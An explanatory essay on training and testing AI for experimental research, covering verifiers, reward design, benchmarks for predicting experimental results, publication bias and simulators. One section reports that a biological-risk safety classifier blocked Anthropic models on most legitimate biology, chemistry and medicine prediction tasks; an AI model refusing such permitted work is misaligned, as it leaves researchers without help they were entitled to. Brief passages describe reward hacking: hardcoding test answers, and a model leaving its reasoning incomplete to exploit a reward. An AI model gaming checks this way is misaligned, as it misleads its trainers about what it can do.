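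Several teams have had more success by training on short runs first. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that agents that cannot yet search properly mostly waste extra turns, so its training starts with a small limit and works up to 75 turns. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends the time limit in stages while training a model on long research tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) got more reliable agents, at lower cost, by training on all the short examples and then half the long ones than by using the full long-horizon training.

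That pattern fits Cotra's averaging formula, with a lot of short practice and a smaller but necessary amount of long practice. However, all of these studies lengthened the chain of actions, and none made the model wait months for its score.

### Software as a test of the long-horizon view

When the AI Futures Project wrote its post, the best model could complete coding tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. The group guessed that about 90% of AI training was next-word prediction and 9% was simple coding problems and short essays, because such tasks are easy to grade and repeat. Developers cannot have a model practise founding a company a billion times, but the group still expected models to progress to much longer tasks, partly by learning general skills, such as planning and organisation, that help with projects of any length.

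They have since done so quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

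This is strong evidence against the simplest long-horizon view, that a model must train on week-long feedback to do week-long work. A rough calculation also counts against that view. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an estimate that effective training compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, has grown 10.7-fold a year. Six years of such growth from GPT-3's 10²³ operations gives about 1.5 × 10²⁹. That is about 200,000 times less than Cotra's median for medium horizons, and it is below even her median for short ones. The comparison is loose because her figures are for transformative AI, and an AI that programs well is a lesser goal, but developers evidently did not need her longer training runs to get this far.

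The retrospective argues that horizons of years were never likely to be necessary, because most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. It attributes Cotra's late forecast, centred on the 2050s, mainly to her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200%. But it confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's H when it concludes that models have outgrown her short-horizon estimate. METR's time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, while H measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model could have a time horizon of a week after training mostly on samples that lasted minutes.

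Defenders of the long-horizon view can reply that software is unusually easy to check. Automatic tests may check a week of programming in minutes, and METR (2026) notes that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training exercise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A laboratory experiment has both problems. A model can spend minutes testing the program that analyses a mouse study, but may have to wait weeks to find out whether the study was worth running.

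The uneven progress of AI gives this reply some support. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, models tried to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

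These failures may have causes other than slow feedback. METR's staff can give an opinion on a proposed evaluation without waiting for an experiment, but they cannot easily write down what makes one good. A model could do badly at such work even if it received every score immediately. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to train models on the same task with the same scores and vary only when the scores arrive.

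## Which parts of experimental research give fast, checkable feedback?

Tasks within one research project can have very different feedback delays. In a mouse study, an AI could practise writing the analysis program thousands of times before the first mouse finished its treatment. The table sorts research tasks by their verifier, the procedure that scores an answer.

| Verifier | Wait for a score | Two example tasks | How a good score can mislead |
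|---|---|---|---|
| A computation | Seconds to hours | Repairing the program that calculates tumour volumes; writing instructions for a laboratory robot | The program works but answers the wrong question |
| A recorded result | Seconds, if someone has already done the experiment | Predicting which compounds shrank tumours in last year's study; working out a compound's purity from old instrument readings | The model has already seen the answer |
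| A quick assay | Hours or days, plus the time to make the sample | Finding a protein that binds its target tightly; raising the yield of a reaction | The protein binds everything else too |
| The final outcome | Months to decades | Finding a drug that extends patients' lives; finding an alloy that lasts 100,000 hours under load | The study stopped too early |

AI is already very good at some tasks that a computation can check. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, which hidden tests then scored. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks. But AI can still fail at simpler work, such as retrieving virus sequences from a public database. Anthropic reports that even the strongest models made too many mistakes at this to build a reliable dataset.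 Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once they could use an ordinary program that fetches the records the same way every time.

A computer can check only part of a laboratory protocol. It can reject one that puts 300 microlitres of liquid into a 200-microlitre well or uses a chemical before the step that prepares it, but it can't determine whether the cells will survive.

Recorded results cover more of the physical world. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from shapes laboratories had already measured. The check can also be very precise. For example, trainers could show a model the raw instrument readings for a compound and compare the model's estimate of its purity with the figure the laboratory recorded.

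Each new molecule needs a new measurement, which some companies now sell as a fast service. Adaptyv Bio lets people or AI agents submit a protein sequence online, converts it into DNA, and uses automated equipment to make and test the protein. Adaptyv and another company, Twist Bioscience, tested Claude's designs for binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, some bound several times more tightly than the best published result, but physical testing still takes weeks. A round of design and testing can therefore be slow even when the assay itself is quick.

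### How a check becomes a reward

The simplest case is a program that checks another program. Suppose a model must repair code that calculates tumour volume from calliper measurements. The trainers write tests with known answers, such as 144 cubic millimetres for a tumour 8 millimetres by 6 and 500 for one 10 by 10. The model writes eight versions, and the computer runs each one against the tests. A version that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes the choices that produced the passing versions more likely, and the model moves on to the next problem.

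A model could cheat by writing a program that prints 144 when given 8 and 6, so trainers hide the tests and change the numbers.

An assay produces a raw reading, so the trainers first have to turn it into a score. Suppose a team wants to make a glowing protein brighter. The model proposes 96 variants, and the laboratory measures them alongside the original protein and an empty well. The trainers could define the reward as:

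reward = log₂ [(variant − empty well) / (original − empty well)]

Suppose the empty well reads 200 and the original protein reads 1,200. With the empty well's 200 subtracted from each reading, a variant that reads 2,200 is twice as bright as the original and gets a reward of 1, while one that reads 700 is half as bright and gets −1. The training procedure compares each reward with the batch average and adjusts the model's weights, and the updated model proposes the next 96 variants.

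Waiting for experimental results would make the *R-Horizon* run much harder to repeat in a lab. At one update per round, its 1,680 updates would take 32 years if each round took a week, as it did for Singh and colleagues. With the nine-hour rounds of Rapp and colleagues, they would take about 21 months, assuming no robots broke down.

The success rate matters too, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Anthropic told The Next Web that 10–15% of designed binders typically work. At 12%, about two-thirds of groups of eight designs would contain at least one success, which is enough to learn from. The trainers would also have to test the proteins against unrelated molecules, or the model might learn to make proteins that stick to molecules indiscriminately.

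An AI can use assay results without being trained on them, by reading them before it proposes the next batch. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that work with laboratory robots in fast design cycles and have found proteins that bind cancer targets at concentrations of a few billionths of a mole per litre. Assay results can also serve as rewards in training, which changes the model's weights, so what it learns from one target might help with another.

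Trainers can avoid most of the laboratory work by using a learned biological model as an approximate verifier. The 3-billion-parameter language model rbio1 learned to reason about cells this way, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in the sciences. Its rewards came from virtual cell models, which predict how cells respond to a change. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes rbio1's task as predicting whether a gene's activity would change, and in which direction.

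For example, the model being trained might answer that switching off gene A lowers the activity of gene B. If the virtual cell model gives this an 80% probability, a "soft" verifier could return a reward of 0.8. A "hard" verifier, which only accepts or rejects answers, would return 1. Both rewards can be computed without growing any cells.

But if the virtual cell model is wrong about one question in five, training will teach the language model its mistakes along with its correct predictions. A common precaution, which *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* also uses, is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it started:

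objective = average reward − β × difference from the original model

A larger β gives the model less room to exploit the verifier's mistakes, but also less room to learn.

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, particularly when the question is whether a gene's activity goes up or down, because a guess is right half the time. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead scientists to test false hypotheses and waste a great deal of laboratory work. It proposes scoring each reasoning step with a model trained on imperfect labels, because experts' labels are too expensive.

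### Mathematics and machine-learning research

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and AI has transformed their field within months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have recently solved dozens of open problems. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

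OpenAI's approach a month earlier depended on failed attempts using few resources. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, just over 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. A laboratory would find it much harder to tolerate nine failures in ten attempts, since nine failed mouse studies with 15 animals each would use 135 mice.

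Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof.

Machine-learning research is closer to laboratory science because it requires experiments, though they run on computers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose such experiments on eight difficult, open-ended tasks. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent always did the programming, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of clock time. At least two human experts tried each task, 24 experts in all, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

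Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would need about 17 hours. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, improvement in their final scores did not accelerate in the same way, so the leading models have recently improved mostly by getting good results with less experimentation.

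This kind of skill could shorten slow research. If an AI had the same advantage in the mouse project, it might need two or three rounds instead of five, saving 12 to 18 weeks. But TasteVal tested machine-learning experiments, and its researchers supplied the problems, so it did not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem.

### A 21-hour search and an unknown function

Anthropic's search for new enzymes had a very fast part and a much slower one. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, among 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) says the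 agents narrowed more than 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20, which they wrote up for people to read.

One of the systems, which Anthropic named ART, has a reverse transcriptase beside a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a major gene-editing technology. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's scientists report that Claude noticed the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. Standard software might have missed them because it sorts sequences by features that people choose in advance.

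A computer can confirm immediately that the repeats exist, but finding out what they do takes laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce separate short pieces of RNA during an infection, which suggests that the virus uses them for something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active. More than three weeks after the announcement, nobody knew what ART does, and no experiment had shown that it could edit genes.

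Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also challenged Anthropic's claim to the discovery. He said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the work, but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them.

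*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre later called the two discoveries essentially the same. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic says its scientists supplied only the first prompt and the laboratory work, and its technical report describes a first phase without human intervention. But Bot Mutiny found that the report also describes a second phase, in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

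Until the Copenhagen team publishes its work, outsiders cannot compare the two findings. The comparison will affect who gets credit for noticing the repeats first, and judgments of how much an AI can discover without expert guidance. It won't shorten the remaining work, because someone still has to find out in a laboratory what the repeats do.

### Do skills carry over from fast tasks to slow ones?

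AI may improve fastest at the parts of research that are easy to check, even if other parts matter more, because developers can most easily train a model on what they can score. A model trained on binding assays might design thousands of proteins that bind tightly but fail in patients. Any designs that laboratories can't test would only add to the backlog.

Software security is a possible example of how the number of discoveries can rise faster than their practical importance. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of new vulnerabilities have sped up, but less so for the more severe ones. Databases of the vulnerabilities that attackers actually exploit are growing much more slowly, though attackers may just need time to catch up.

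Fast and slow research require many of the same skills. Whether an experiment takes an hour or a year, a good researcher includes a control group, notices an odd reading and drops an idea when the evidence contradicts it. A model that has learned these skills on fast tasks may need only a few results from slow experiments to become good at slow research.

There is some evidence that skills transfer between fast tasks. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes later biology models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained on a mixture of tasks and did significantly better than models trained on a single task. Claude's binders may be another example, since Claude is a general-purpose model and its designs worked in real assays. But Anthropic also trains Claude in biology, so it is hard to know how much of this skill came from other training.

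Choosing what to study seems to transfer less well than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This kind of judgment is also harder to score. Anthropic built a test of it from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

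*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions well but did much worse on the specific approaches. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment, since a good idea may not be published the following year.

None of these tests required a model to choose an experiment whose outcome would take months. Researchers could test whether learning from fast feedback transfers to such choices by training a model on quick binding assays and then asking it to choose between drug candidates whose clinical trials have already ended. They would have to make sure the model had not been exposed to the trial results.

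## Can an AI learn research judgment from experiments already done?

AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from almost half a century of other people's experiments. Since 1971, laboratories have deposited the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 of them by 2020. Solving one structure could take months or years, but once it was in the archive, DeepMind could give AlphaFold only the protein's sequence and score the predicted shape against the archived structure almost immediately.

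A model can also do well on old structures by memorising them, so it had to be tested on structures it could not have seen. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest that uses proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is comparable in accuracy to an experiment.

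Few fields have an archive as suitable for training a model as the one for protein structures. Every entry records a protein's shape in the same format, and the protein's sequence largely determines that shape, so the sequence gives a model most of the information it needs. Leading journals required authors to deposit their structures. When a laboratory failed to solve a structure, it left a gap in the archive rather than a wrong entry. Mouse studies are much messier. The result can depend on the strain, dose, supplier and handling of the animals, and the paper may omit some of these details. If a compound had no effect, the study may never be published.

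### Turning a finished study into a question

To teach research judgment more broadly, trainers have to turn ordinary papers into questions that describe what the researchers did and ask the AI to predict what they found. Doing this well is expensive. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used specialists to write and check 405 questions, which took 7,380 hours and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

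A language model can extract questions far more cheaply, but it makes mistakes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used one to collect thousands of comparisons from AI papers. After people had corrected the test questions, a further check of 400 still found errors in 11%. The rate fell to 2.5% by the fourth such check.

Trainers then split the papers by date, using older ones for practice and those that appeared after the model's training data ends for the test. A random split might put nearly identical experiments from the same laboratory in both practice and test.

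Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a compound shrank the tumours in one of last year's mouse studies. Trainers can mark this with a Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the tumours shrank and 0 if they did not. A model that gave a 70% chance of shrinkage scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they shrank and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they did not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Trainers negate the score to use it as a reward.

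The Brier score, where lower is better, favours probabilities that match the actual success rate. If 70 of 100 similar compounds work, a model that assigns each a 70% chance of working averages 0.21, while one that assigns each 95% averages 0.27.

However, a common training method can undo this. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a small language model on the results of real experiments that altered genes in cells. The model had to give the probability that changing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, which also favours honesty. Yet the model became extremely overconfident when trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method described earlier that divides each reward by the group's standard deviation.

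The division causes the problem, as an example with the Brier score (where lower is better) shows. Suppose the true chance that a compound works is 70%, and the model tries two answers, 70% and 90%. The 90% answer scores slightly better if the compound works (0.01 against 0.09) but much worse if it fails (0.81 against 0.49). After the division, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases, so a big loss counts no more than a small gain. Since the compound usually works, training pushes the model towards 90%.

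Removing the division cut the average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies from 29 percentage points to about 4. The model was right 67–68% of the time either way, so a trainer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

### How well can models predict experiments?

Sherburn points out that a researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't have to run the experiment. Several benchmarks measure how accurately AI models predict experimental results.

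In BrainBench, one of the first such tests, models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that the models did better than the experts. A model with extra training on the neuroscience literature did better still, and the models were more often right when they were more confident.

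Recognising the correct result from a list is easier than predicting it without one. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the answer choices from multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped for almost every model.

The questions in *SciPredict* come from physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 2025. About 40% are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a number or a written answer. Without web access, 15 models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

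The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer without an experiment. They got about 80% right on the questions they considered easiest to answer this way, and about 5% on those they thought impossible. The models got about 20% right however predictable they rated the question. A laboratory could use the experts' ratings to decide which experiments to skip, though the experts' predictions would still be wrong for about one in five of those. The models' ratings would be no help with this decision. But the models did do better on questions that people had rated as predictable, so for now a person could decide when to trust a model's prediction.

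Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models and gave them far more help. Each had up to eight hours, a web connection and a computer on which to run simulations. One task described 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed in a single additive, and the model had to rank them by yield. The score is a rank correlation:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n × (n² − 1)]

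Here n is the number of experiments. If a model ranks four reactions correctly except that it swaps the top two, two ranks are each off by one, and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Random rankings score 0 on average.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, on 100 tasks from recent papers. At the median score of 0.40, a model typically puts about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a laboratory decide what to test first, but it's a poor substitute for running the tests.

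GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium, but its score did not detectably improve. The models' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so a second model will often repeat the first one's mistake.

One error the models shared was predicting steady trends too often. Where the experiments differed in something like temperature or concentration, 25% of the models' rankings rose or fell almost perfectly with it, compared with 11% of the real rankings. This error would probably do less harm in ordinary research, because the benchmark's designers deliberately avoided experiments with a simple trend. They also chose many of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, so the scores are only a rough guide to how models would do on a typical experiment.

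### Why did some models refuse?

Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks, and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused 69. All of these refusals came from a safety classifier, which screens for biological risk and stops the model when it detects any. It blocked both models on every medicine task and on most of the biology and chemistry tasks. The other eleven set-ups, including some with other Anthropic models, refused five public tasks in total.

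Because of the refusals, Opus 5.5's average of 0.478 is based on 44 tasks, mostly in materials science, although Tu and colleagues adjusted the averages for which tasks each model had completed. GPT-6 Astra refused none of the public tasks and averaged 0.431 at medium effort. The refusals don't show whether the models could have predicted the results, but Opus 5.5 might also refuse to help a laboratory plan a drug experiment, however good its judgment was.

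### What happens when models train on old results?

These benchmarks all test models that were not trained specifically for the task. Other studies have trained models on past results and then measured the improvement on later experiments.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 comparisons from AI research. In each, the model had to pick which of two methods had done better, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules. Training raised its accuracy on later papers from 51.9%, barely above chance, to 77%. In a smaller test of 45 pairs, the full system, which could also search older papers, got 64.4% right, while a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%.

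Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model could do well by always picking the newer one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older method had won. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time. That is a much smaller improvement over guessing than on published ideas, and the sample is small, but no model could have read those results beforehand.

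The trained model gave only an answer. When the researchers instead trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy stayed at about 48%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reinforcement learning alone led the model to exploit the reward and leave its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers first trained it on examples of good reasoning.

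These experiments ran on computers, where predicting results is still hard even for the newest models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 5.5's predictions explained only about half of the variation in how well 288 machine-learning ideas worked.

The best evidence from biology comes from CRISPR screens, in which researchers alter thousands of genes to find "hits", the genes that affect a trait such as drug resistance. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) turns completed screens into a task with ten rounds. In each round, the model chooses 100 genes and is shown which were hits before it chooses again. The results are already recorded, so each round takes only computer time.

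They trained a small specialised model on 1,349 screens from before 2021. Part of its reward depended on finding more hits than a version that had no access to the earlier results, which trained it to use the feedback. They then tested it on 20 screens from after 2021. In these tests, a general language model chose the genes in the first three rounds. The table shows how many hits each approach found compared with random choice.

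| Method | Hits compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| Two methods that learn only from the current screen | 2.4 and 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model | 4.8 times |
| The specialised model alone | 4.8 times |
| A language model for three rounds, then the specialised model | 5.7 times |

The combination found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes. The language models started with a lot of biological knowledge but learned little during the game. When the researchers hid the results from Gemini 3.1 Pro, its score fell only from 4.7 to 4.4. The specialised model started slowly but kept improving as results came in.

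Some of this skill carried over to unfamiliar experiments. The specialised model's score dropped only from 4.83 to 4.59 when every screen of the same general type was removed from its training. Increasing the number of training screens from one to 1,349 more than doubled performance, with no sign of levelling off, while making the model nearly 40 times larger hardly helped. If that trend continues, a larger archive would produce a better model, but expanding the archive would require running more screens.

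Edwards and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a live experiment. The original laboratories tested nearly every gene at once, so ten rounds of 100 genes would have taken them longer. Choosing genes in rounds makes sense when testing the whole genome is too expensive.

The same researchers trained a general language model on the old screens. Training it to copy a stronger model's choices raised its score from 2.65 to 3.56, and reinforcement learning on the recorded results raised it to 3.69.

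*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could name the most likely hits in a screen without any feedback. Training an open model on old screens improved its score on later ones by 1% with one method and by 7% once reinforcement learning was added. On the newest screens the gains were 32% and 23%, but there were only 19 of these screens, from five papers. Models still have plenty of room to improve, since the results of one screen predicted those of a repeat almost twice as well as the best language model did.

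Training on a researcher's own data may help more. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that a trained model was 71% better than the original at predicting how people would respond under new conditions, and 49% better for new outcomes. The new conditions came from studies the model had already trained on, which makes them much easier to predict than an entirely new study. But a team that has finished part of a project and is deciding what to try next faces a similar task.

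Hospital records are another large archive. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) turned completed patient records into questions about what happened next, and an open model trained on them slightly outperformed GPT-5. Like the cell-culture records in the earlier nutrient example, hospital records can mislead a model about which treatments helped, because doctors often choose treatments based on how sick the patient is.

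### Has the model already seen the answer?

A model that has read about an experiment can appear to predict it. De Brouwer and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on screens whose papers had more citations, as it would if it remembered discussions of them. Language models also lost more of their advantage on the newest screens than a model trained only on the old screens did. They still led there, so their lead did not come only from memory.

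*DeepImagine* (2026) warns that older tests of clinical trial prediction probably include outcomes that language models have already read. It uses questions from *CT Open* (2026), which asks for the probability of each possible result, and includes only trials with no results released before 31 August 2025. *AUTOCT* (2025) lets a model search the literature but blocks anything published after the trial began. This prevents the model from looking up the result, but the model may still have learned it in training. To rule that out, a test has to use trials whose results were released after the model's training data ends.

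Unpublished experiments avoid both kinds of leak. Tu and colleagues included 16 private tasks based on such experiments, and twelve of the thirteen set-ups still beat random ranking on them. Scores varied widely between measurements. Every model ranked a set of liquid battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conducted ions (0.89 to 0.95). When the models ranked the same liquids by the range of voltages they could withstand, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07, no better than guessing. A laboratory might safely postpone the conductivity test, but it would have to measure the voltage range.

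### Experiments missing from the record

Laboratories are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so a model trained on published results can learn that experiments work far more often than they do. Suppose laboratories test 1,000 compounds, of which 100 work, and publish 80 of the successes but only 90 of the 900 failures. The literature then contains 170 results, 47% of them successes, although the true success rate is 10%.

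A test on held-out papers won't reveal the mistake, because those papers have the same bias. In this example, a model that gives every compound a 47% chance gets an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 on the published results, and one that gives the true figure of 10% gets 0.39. In a laboratory that counts all its failures, the first model gets 0.23 and the second gets 0.09. Training on the literature would therefore favor the model that is worse in practice. Splitting the papers by date doesn't help if newer papers also leave out failures.

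This bias does less harm when a study reports everything it tested. A CRISPR screen records the thousands of genes that had no effect along with the few that did, which is one reason screens make good training data. Tu and colleagues likewise used only papers that gave a measurement for every experiment. But an entire study can still go unpublished if it finds nothing interesting. Companies could train on their internal records, which should contain many more of their failures, though other developers usually can't see those records.

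Papers also leave out details that affect the result. Suppose two laboratories give mice the same compound, one with food and one without, and the compound works only with food. If neither paper mentions the food, a model's training data will contain what looks like the same experiment with opposite results. Its best prediction is then a 50% chance of success, however much it trains. De Brouwer and colleagues found that entries in the public database of screens were often incomplete or unclear about whether altering a gene increased or decreased the trait, and used a language model to help fill in the gaps. Some published results are also wrong, as a later section discusses.

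Experiments that nobody ran are the hardest gap to fill. Scientists choose experiments they expect to be interesting, affordable and publishable, so the archive reflects their preferences as well as their results. In *AssayBench*, 70% of the training screens measured how well cells grew or survived. Every model tested for such biases also named disease-related genes too often, probably because people have written so much about them.

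Some researchers deliberately train models on human taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two papers received more citations, then uses that model to reward another for the ideas it proposes. Citations show what other scientists found useful, but they can also reflect fashion. A model trained this way might learn to avoid neglected subjects, even where a cheap experiment would teach researchers a great deal.

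Trainers who rely on measured results can score an AI's choice of experiment only if someone has already run that experiment. If chemists tested 500 compounds and rejected 5,000 without testing them, a model can learn which of the 500 worked but not whether the chemists were right to reject the others. If it proposes one of the rejected compounds, the trainers have to guess the score, simulate the experiment or run it.

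A laboratory could start to fill the gap by choosing a few experiments at random in each round. If it tests 96 protein variants at a time, it might pick 90 with the model's help and draw the other six at random from those the model and the scientists would have rejected. Those six results would show how often the rejections are mistaken, but they would take as long to arrive as the other 90.

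## Can simulation replace the wait for a real experiment?

Instead of running an experiment, researchers can sometimes use a simulator, a program that predicts an experiment's result from a description of it. An AI could run thousands of simulated experiments for practice during a single mouse study, and a laboratory could use a simulator to avoid experiments that would probably fail. Both uses depend on how closely the predictions match real measurements, which varies a lot between simulators of molecules, cells and patients.

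### Molecules and materials

Physics-based simulators start from quantum mechanics, which determines how electrons arrange themselves around a set of atoms and how much energy the arrangement has. Chemists can solve its equations exactly only for the smallest molecules, so they mostly use an approximation called density functional theory. To simulate movement, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. For something as large as a protein, it usually gets the forces from simpler formulas.

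Atoms vibrate so fast that each step of a simulation can cover only about 2 femtoseconds, or 2 millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein for one microsecond therefore takes 500 million steps, or 28 hours on a computer that manages 5,000 steps a second. If the protein needs a full second to change shape, the same computer would have to run for more than 3,000 years, far longer than the experiment would take.

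A neural network can replace the quantum calculation at each step of a simulation, often running thousands of times faster. Developers calculate the energies and forces for a large number of atomic arrangements and train the network to predict them. Because the network is trained on calculations rather than measurements, it reproduces any errors in the approximation, and it adds errors of its own on arrangements unlike those in its training data.

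Small errors in energy can matter a great deal. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the true value. The strength with which a drug binds its target depends exponentially on energy:

error in binding strength = e^(energy error / RT)

Binding strength depends exponentially on the binding energy divided by RT, which is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole therefore makes the predicted binding about 5 times too strong or too weak, and an error of 2 makes it wrong by a factor of nearly 30. A calculation with errors this large can separate tight binders from molecules that hardly bind, but it can't reliably rank two similar drugs.

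A calculation can also be correct but irrelevant. Materials scientists often calculate whether a perfect crystal would be stable at absolute zero, but they can't infer from the result whether they can make it in a furnace. In *Science Prediction Universe*, some AI agents made a similar mistake, using their computing time to calculate quantities that had little to do with the result they were supposed to predict.

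### Cells

A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, so nobody can simulate a whole cell atom by atom. "Virtual cell" models learn from experiments instead. Researchers switch a gene off, boost it or add a drug, and measure how the activity of thousands of genes changes. A model trained on these results predicts what an untested change would do. Researchers first train some models on millions of undisturbed cells, hoping the models will learn how genes relate to one another.

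Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with deliberately crude predictions. In one test, the models trained on experiments that boosted 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, and then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The crude method simply added the two genes' separate effects:

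predicted activity = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

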